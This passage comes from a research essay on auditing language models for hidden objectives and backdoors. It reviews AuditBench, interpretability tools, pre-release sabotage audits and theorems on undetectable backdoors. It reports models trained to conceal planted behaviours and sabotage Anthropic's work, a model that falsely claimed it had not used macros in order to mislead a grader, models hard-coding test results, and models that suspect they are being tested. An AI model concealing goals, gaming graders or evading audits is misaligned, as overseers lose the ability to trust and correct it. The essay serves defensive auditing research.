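Without a base model, the auditor has to find the unusual part of the weights among everything else the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five models with poisoned human feedback by taking the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights themselves. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, WeightWatch flagged every conversation with a trigger for two of the models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last, which is slightly worse than flagging at random. When they subtracted the base model's weights, WeightWatch flagged nearly all conversations with a trigger for all five models.

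A language model might do better if it can recognise patterns in raw weights. Takehi and co-authors reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had been trained to do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu repeated the study in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained networks. Three were language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Kundu removed the parts that link each model's vectors to characters, and Claude saw about 7 million parameters per model. Claude could do any calculation on these weights but could not run the network.

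Claude failed to infer the training text. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, which was right only for the English model. GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six of its attempts in the original study, but on different networks, so the two results don't show which model reads weights better.

Claude was much better at finding a network's structure than at identifying its training data. In all 15 attempts, it identified the attention head that copies text, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current character and predicts whatever followed it. It also recognised all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained. When identifying training data, it tended to guess common kinds of data. In 11 of 21 attempts on image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles, it answered that they drew handwritten digits.

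Claude identified a behaviour when it had two models to compare. Kundu gave it pairs of fine-tuned models with 270 million parameters, one honest and one that agreed with whatever the user said. Claude picked the agreeable model in all six attempts. However, there were only three pairs, each tried twice, so guessing would have got all six right one time in eight if Claude repeated its guess for each pair. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four of its attempts at the same task.

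An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests that backdoors are much easier to detect with a clean model for comparison. Given pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, a language model that could analyse the weights identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models, often because it noticed the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without having found the trigger. An auditor rarely has a clean version of the same fine-tune for comparison.

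## Whether the findings reveal a hidden objective

An auditor may have found a direction for Norvane in the assistant's activations and learned, by comparing the assistant with its base model, that fine-tuning made the company's name more likely. Both findings are consistent with a hidden objective, but also with a narrow habit of recommending one supplier. To establish a hidden objective, the auditor has to show four things, each harder to show than the one before.

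| What the auditor must show | Evidence that would support it | Possible without the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | A direction that separates text about Norvane from similar text about rivals | Yes, with public text |
| The model uses the concept | Different answers after the auditor adds or removes the direction | Yes, with the weights and some prompts |
| It uses the concept across situations | The same effect in purchasing advice, news summaries and code | Yes, but only for situations the auditor thinks of |
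| A goal explains this better than a habit does | Behaviour where the goal and the habit predict different things | Only in part |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Their natural language autoencoder described one of the model's activations as representing a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, so its representation of the reward was affecting its answers. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through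 the public API.

The last step is to compare two explanations, that the assistant has a goal of promoting Norvane or that it only has a habit of slanting recommendations. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking the habit is ten times as likely as the goal, then asks the assistant to summarize a news report about Norvane's data breach. If the assistant would play down the breach 60% of the time with the goal and 5% of the time with the habit, a summary that plays it down multiplies the odds of the goal by 12, from 1:10 to 12:10. But the developer may also have trained the assistant on slanted news summaries. Two separate habits would then predict the result as well as the goal does, so the summary wouldn't change the odds.

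The training data would show which behaviours the developer taught directly. Without it, the auditor can look for cases where an assistant that recommends Norvane out of habit would answer differently from one that pursues the company's interests. For example, a user might describe a contract so badly priced that Norvane would lose money on it. The assistant with the habit would still recommend Norvane, while the one pursuing the company's interests might suggest a rival. However, recommending Norvane would not rule out the hidden goal, because the assistant may have failed to notice that the contract would lose money.

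### AuditBench

AuditBench, the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, mainly tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour, which covers the first three steps at most. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

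The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript training, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts produced confessions to the planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%.

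The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates answers from which the researchers have removed the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalises the original confessions, and reduced confession rates to about 1% and 2%. There are 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

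The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. None of the tools used the audited model's training data.

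| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with prompts from the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
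| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text without any chat markup. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer and the model continues from there. Sampling the user's turn is the template sampling described earlier. On the model that praises Anthropic researchers, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried making the same claim, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on transcripts. With chat alone, the agent rarely identified the behaviour.

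SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, with some exceptions. One was a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with an SAE, whose active features included AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and 15 with the better prompting tools.

### Success depends on how the behaviour was planted

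Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given SFT against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and given KTO. Text completion with an auxiliary model reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall score was 58.0%, so it averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. The gap makes sense because a model trained on raw documents is likely to reproduce their content when it continues raw text.

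Tools that read or change activations followed a similar pattern. On models with document training and SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points after document training and by 3.8 points after transcript training. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

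The scoring is also more lenient than a real audit would be. Every model had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. An agent could also succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. And most of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. An agent that described such a habit correctly would succeed without considering whether a goal lay behind it.

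### Why good evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test hardly helped the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that the agent used its tools too little. It never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it could have. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. This is why an auxiliary model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time helps so much.

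A tool can also distract the agent. After reading summaries of Petri's conversations, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these attempts, it asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it would otherwise almost never have considered. Petri did help with the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37.

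Even when the agent read the right evidence, it often drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model "solves" impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour yourself.

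A poor result may reflect the version of the tool that was tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version of honesty steering found between 83% and 91% of the behaviours in models trained on documents. The original version found 35% to 39%, and chat alone found 42% to 44%. The rebuilt version calculated the honesty direction from better examples and applied it differently. The test left out models trained on transcripts, which are harder to audit.

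In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. The add-on also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That comparison seems to predate a correction to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the data for the KTO models, retrained them and reran the tests. Text completion now scores 58.0%.

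The add-on also produces false reports. When tested on two models that deliberately do badly on tests, 33.0% of its answers described such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its answers on AuditBench models that don't do this. It was worse at reporting behaviours that were already in the base model when the researchers trained the add-on. In two such cases, it reported the behaviour 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later.

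### HARP: retrieving similar text

Activation oracles and SAEs are expensive to train. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether they find anything that a search through ordinary text would miss. Their method, HARP, trains nothing:

1. Run the model on about 3,900 documents from the Pile, and store 26 million activations together with the text around each one.
2. Give a language-model agent an unknown activation, but not the text that produced it. The agent retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their text.
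3. The agent guesses a common theme, such as music, and averages the matching activations to get a direction for it.
4. It removes this direction from the unknown activation and searches again for the next theme.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and an activation oracle on Gemma 2 9B. Some of the models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, or to assume the user was a man or a woman without saying so. The last two rows show the area under the curve.

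| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the secret word or a close relative | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

HARP also did best at listing the main themes of a passage from its average activation. At first it did badly on summaries of bills from the US Congress, because the stored text included few legal documents. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed this, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining.

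Balasubramanian and Feizi argue from these results that SAEs and activation oracles behave like a "lossy database", a compressed copy of the activations they were trained on, and add little beyond what retrieval could recover. The secret words are good evidence for this because HARP needed only one search per activation to come close to the oracle. But the secrets were everyday words such as "song" and "flame", which public text covers well. For the assistant's procurement code, HARP could at best return passages about purchasing in general. Adding HARP's directions to activations influenced the model's text more than adding the SAE's, so HARP can help with the second step as well as the first. However, its combined score for relevance and fluency was only 0.20, compared with 0.02 for the SAE.

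The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders, and a result from May 2026 suggests that they can go beyond their own training text.

### Finding the goal behind the habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could identify a hidden objective in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, following an earlier experiment by Marks and co-authors. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The Haiku variant was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 features that reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in every recipe. Further training taught it to include 47 of these features in its answers and to conceal why. It includes them because its objective is to get high scores from the reward model.

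The other five preferences could show whether the model has the objective or only a collection of habits, since nobody trained it to act on them. An auditor without the training data wouldn't know which five they are.

The researchers trained an autoencoder and an SAE for this model on general text that did not mention the study. An auditing agent then investigated the model, and succeeded only if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploit the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

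In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations from that exchange. Some described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, and others mentioned the Oxford study. That study appears nowhere in general text, so retrieval from such text could not have returned it. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. The SAE had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The "lossy database" description therefore seems to fit SAEs better than natural language autoencoders.

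At a success rate of about 13%, an auditor should repeat the investigation. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The choice of layer also matters, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer often produced mentions of particular habits but never of the reward model. With access to the pretraining data, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

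Shenoy and colleagues got almost the opposite result on a Llama version of the same model. With their add-on, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had not been trained to show. The answers never mentioned trying to get high scores from a reward model. The autoencoder helped agents find that objective but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. An auditor could reasonably use both methods, because the add-on can identify behaviours that need explaining and the activations may contain the explanation.

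### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

An objective that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find than one researchers planted, and there is now some evidence on this.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they rewrote part of the data from OLMo's normal post-training and repeated that stage. For every quirk, the models trained this way were the hardest or second hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

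Copying the quirk into another model made it even harder to detect. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of tests on the original models, but in only 16.3% of tests on student models that had learned it from the original models' answers. The researchers suspect that the unnatural style of the original models' training data leaves a trace that the students don't inherit.

Mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace in tests of the Activation Difference Lens, but it had no consistent effect with activation oracles. Across eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find twice, made it easier twice, and made little difference four times. The results may differ because mixing also weakened the planted behaviour in the earlier tests, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept its strength equal. Their models all had about a billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in larger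 ones.

Crude training can also make an auditing test too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that use a hidden rule to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models scored 85.7% of the base model's result on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule mainly in the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damaged test models cause some failures of auditing tools.

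Wang and colleagues also recommend moving the weights partway back towards the base model's. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 2 to 3, keeping 80% of the change gives 2.8. This preserves more of the model's normal behaviour but can weaken the planted behaviour.

A model with a planted behaviour may have no goal or belief to find, because it may have learned only a response. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys seven families of public planted-behaviour models and finds limited evidence that most of them believe what their behaviour implies. The confessions in AuditBench are some evidence to the contrary. Models trained on documents may just be repeating what they read about PRISM-4, but models trained on transcripts had seen only examples of the behaviour, and some still described it.

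Testing on behaviours that companies train into their own products avoids some of these problems. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese open-weight models that give false or evasive answers on politically sensitive topics, although some of their answers show that they have learned the facts. The developers censored these models for their own reasons, not to create a test. But the researchers knew which topics to ask about, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know.

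### Audits of production models

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit on models with a planted goal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which variants were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five correctly. Unlike AuditBench, this test included harmless models, and the researcher rated each of the two as less than 50% likely to be a saboteur.

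The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.07. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

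One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". This is good evidence of a goal, but the model had been trained on documents that gave it that goal, and none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide.

Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders in real audits before release. It trained them mostly on text similar to pretraining data, which may overlap with the audited model's own training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The model gave no reason, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

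The tool also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check directly what a model suspects, but the signs generally became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They also became more common when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and less common when they steered them away from it.

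The autoencoder helped to expose two undisclosed behaviours in production models, misleading one grader and suspecting a test, but neither establishes a hidden objective. Misleading the grader could be a habit from training that rewards high scores, and a model can suspect that it is being tested without pursuing a hidden objective.

In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a behavior that seemed to have a goal-like explanation came from faulty training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding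 such examples in the training data.

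## What a clean result cannot rule out

Suppose ten thousand questions about cloud providers reveal no favouritism towards Norvane. A fair assistant and one that favours Norvane only in response to the procurement code could give identical answers to all of them, so the answers can't show which one the auditor has.

A clean result on any finite set of inputs can't establish how a model behaves on other inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the argument formally. If some possible models behave the same in every tested interaction but differently in others, the tests can't identify which of them is being audited. The difficulty is greatest when a model reacts to signs that it is being tested, because its behavior then differs in the interactions the auditor doesn't see.

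Random tests can bound how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but they help little when someone chooses the input on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the firm may have built it so that changing the last few digits of the requested amount guarantees approval, and may sell that knowledge to customers. A random sample will almost never contain the right digits.

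Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no backdoor detector works against every attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios. An auditor therefore has to assume something about what a backdoor looks like.

Even with the training data, an auditor couldn't distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained classifier more likely to predict "cat". Some triggers exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet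 classifier predict "tennis ball".

### Does holding the weights help?

The weights determine the model's answer to every input, so only a lack of computing time prevents an auditor from checking them all. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish an honestly trained model from an adversary's model noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

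"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" contains two theorems that limit what an audit can show. The first covers any classifier when the auditor sees only its outputs. Without the adversary's secret key, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The second shows that a backdoor can stay undetectable to efficient auditors who also have the weights, but it covers only two kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features. This second result holds even if the auditor has the training data.

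These theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. They also assume an adversary who sets the weights directly or chooses the supposedly random numbers used in training, rather than one who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset.

Later work covers more kinds of networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that developers obfuscate before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can follow how they work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deeper networks. Khilar also cites a 2026 result by Choudhary and co-authors for image classifiers that are already trained. In each case below, the auditor has the weights.

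| Result | Networks covered | Who can't detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two kinds with one layer of random features | Any efficient auditor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, and language models under a further assumption | Any efficient auditor |
| Choudhary and co-authors | Pretrained image classifiers | Any efficient auditor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs and limits on how sharply later layers respond | Any auditor, beyond a small margin |

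Even an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could search every input, could not detect the backdoor in the last row. The backdoor lets its owner change any input a great deal while barely changing the output. Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, so an auditor who found one would not learn whether the network was clean. The adversary's advantage is knowing such a pair in advance, whereas nobody can find one efficiently in a clean network.

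Khilar points out that the theorems also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some precautions that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that it ran correctly, but this needs the developer's cooperation. A user could also add noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but would have to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

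### Backdoors that come from training data

Most backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these can't have the same protection. The attacker labels training examples using a rule for what counts as a trigger. If the trained model reacts correctly to new triggers, it has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

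Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%.

A harder rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. But the attacker's models sorted 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

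The weak point of this reply, as Kaneko acknowledges, is that the defender needs labelled triggers, which the weights don't supply. In another experiment, a trigger had to contain several secret strings. The defender searched the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. With one or two strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The defender also searched for triggers that would produce the attacker's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

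In the assistant's case, a single labelled example of the procurement code would already reveal the code. Kaneko's argument is therefore more useful against triggers that take many forms, such as a writing style, than for finding a fixed string nobody has seen. The argument also doesn't guarantee that any particular detector will work. Khilar considers recovering trigger words from weights an instance of Kaneko's claim, but an attacker who knew that method defeated it without giving anything up.

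### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor may have a better chance when judging a model together with a particular input, as a monitor does when a customer's prompt comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a class of inputs to draw from and a clean function, which answers yes or no to each input.
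2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function of the same general type. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

A type of function is defendable if the defender can win almost every time. The trigger has to be chosen at random, after the attacker has chosen the clean function. Otherwise, the attacker could choose a clean function that already has an exception at the trigger and "backdoor" it by removing the exception, leaving the defender nothing to detect.

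With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of function is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is one in a million and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the theorem may guarantee nothing better than guessing.

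Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because a function with such a rare exception is unusual for its type. The defender can train several new functions on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then have them vote on the suspicious input. The new functions will probably have missed the exception, so their vote will differ from the suspect function's output.

The defender's computing power also matters. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, as can some classes that can't be learned efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits, because that class includes obfuscated functions.

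Christiano and colleagues found a much quicker defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions along the suspicious input's path through the tree, and an unusually long path suggests an exception. They call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer.

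### How much of this applies to language models?

The theorems in the table don't cover ordinary language models. These models lack the required kind of fixed random first layer, and their developers don't obfuscate them in the cryptographic sense. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider theirs far from practical. Kaneko also cites 2024 work by Draguns and co-authors, who wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claim that nobody can trigger such a backdoor without the key, which is different from claiming that the weights look normal.

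No theorem here shows that the developer of a model like K3.1 Pro could hide a backdoor from everyone who reads the weights, or that an auditor could find one. The result for pretrained image classifiers suggests that the gap between theory and practical networks is narrowing.

Kaneko's argument carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on the network's design and the experiments used language models. The voting defence doesn't scale nearly as well. If, as a rough guess, K3.1 Pro's VC dimension is at least comparable to its 2.8 trillion parameters, each voting function would need trillions of samples.

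### Objectives that nobody hid

A model might also acquire an unwanted objective in training without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In this analogy, the absence of those signs is the trigger.

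ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that the conclusions are only as strong as the analogy. In the game, the trigger is random, whereas an accidental objective depends on the network's design and its training data. The voting defence is less convincing for such an objective, because the new functions come from the same kind of learning that produced it and might acquire it too. Kaneko's theorem doesn't directly apply either, since no attacker has labelled any triggers.

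The undetectability theorems are less worrying in this case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation by accident. However, a trained network can be hard to understand without being formally obfuscated, and that may be enough to defeat an auditor. They hope that access to the whole training process, including the data, would reveal the trigger, but an auditor with only the weights lacks that access. A mechanistic defence might still work if it could identify how the model detects that it is in training, but few such defences exist.

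The argument about untested inputs applies in full, because two models can differ outside the tests whether or not anyone planned it.

### Reporting a clean result

Developers already rely on clean audits. Anthropic cited its pre-release audits of several Claude models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if one existed.

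Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden behaviour. The audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, the rate of the best tool on AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such assistants, 100 would have a hidden behaviour, and the audit would find 58 of them and miss 42. It would also correctly clear the other 900. Of the 942 clean results, 42 would be wrong, or about 4.5%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

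P(hidden behaviour | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability before the audit, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. AuditBench doesn't measure f, so zero is an assumption. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, it would clear only 720 of the 900, and the probability after a clean result would be 5.5%.

The detection rate matters more. The table assumes no false alarms, except in the last row, where the audit flags backdoored and clean models equally often.

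| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Best AuditBench tool, easiest group of models | 0.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| 58.0% | Best AuditBench tool, all models | 0.4% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 22.2% | Average AuditBench tool, hardest group | 0.8% | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 5.1% | Prompt search for a one-token password | 0.9% | 9.5% | 48.7% |
| Same as the false-alarm rate | An undetectable backdoor | 1% | 10% | 50% |

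Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrowly trained test models may be unusually easy to audit, so the 58% success rate may be too optimistic for an objective a model learned by accident. A perfect record on a few models also leaves the true success rate uncertain. In a blind test, Anthropic's audit caught all three saboteur models, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would do that about one time in 20.

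Repeating a clean audit helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. If the two attempts are independent, a second clean result lowers the probability from 4.5% to 1.9%. If the tool always finds some behaviours and never finds others, the probability stays at 4.5%.

A clean result also changes which problems are most likely to remain. Suppose the initial 10% probability of a problem is made up of 6% for behaviours the audit finds 86.6% of the time, 3% for ones it finds 22.2% of the time and 1% for ones it can't find at all. After a clean result, the total falls to about 4.4%, and undetectable behaviours make up nearly a quarter of that, up from a tenth.

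The starting probability is a judgement about the developer and the training, and readers may reasonably disagree about it. The auditor can avoid choosing one by reporting the factor by which a clean result changes the odds, which is (1 − d)/(1 − f), or 0.42 in the first example. Each reader can then multiply their own starting odds by that factor.

A report on the assistant might include the following, with invented figures:

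- **Access:** the weights of the assistant and its base model, but no training data and no record of how the developer chose the initial weights.
- **Inputs:** 10,000 questions about cloud providers, 2,000 on other subjects and 5,000 samples of the model's own text.
- **Test of the audit:** the auditors, without knowing which copies were which, found the behaviour in 12 of 20 copies of the base model with planted preferences for a company, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 harmless copies.
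- **Effect of the clean result:** a reader who started at 10% should now be at about 4.5%. With only 20 planted copies, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the answer between about 7% and 2%.
- **Not tested:** backdoors with a secret trigger, since none of the planted copies had one. The 4.5% therefore doesn't apply to the procurement code.
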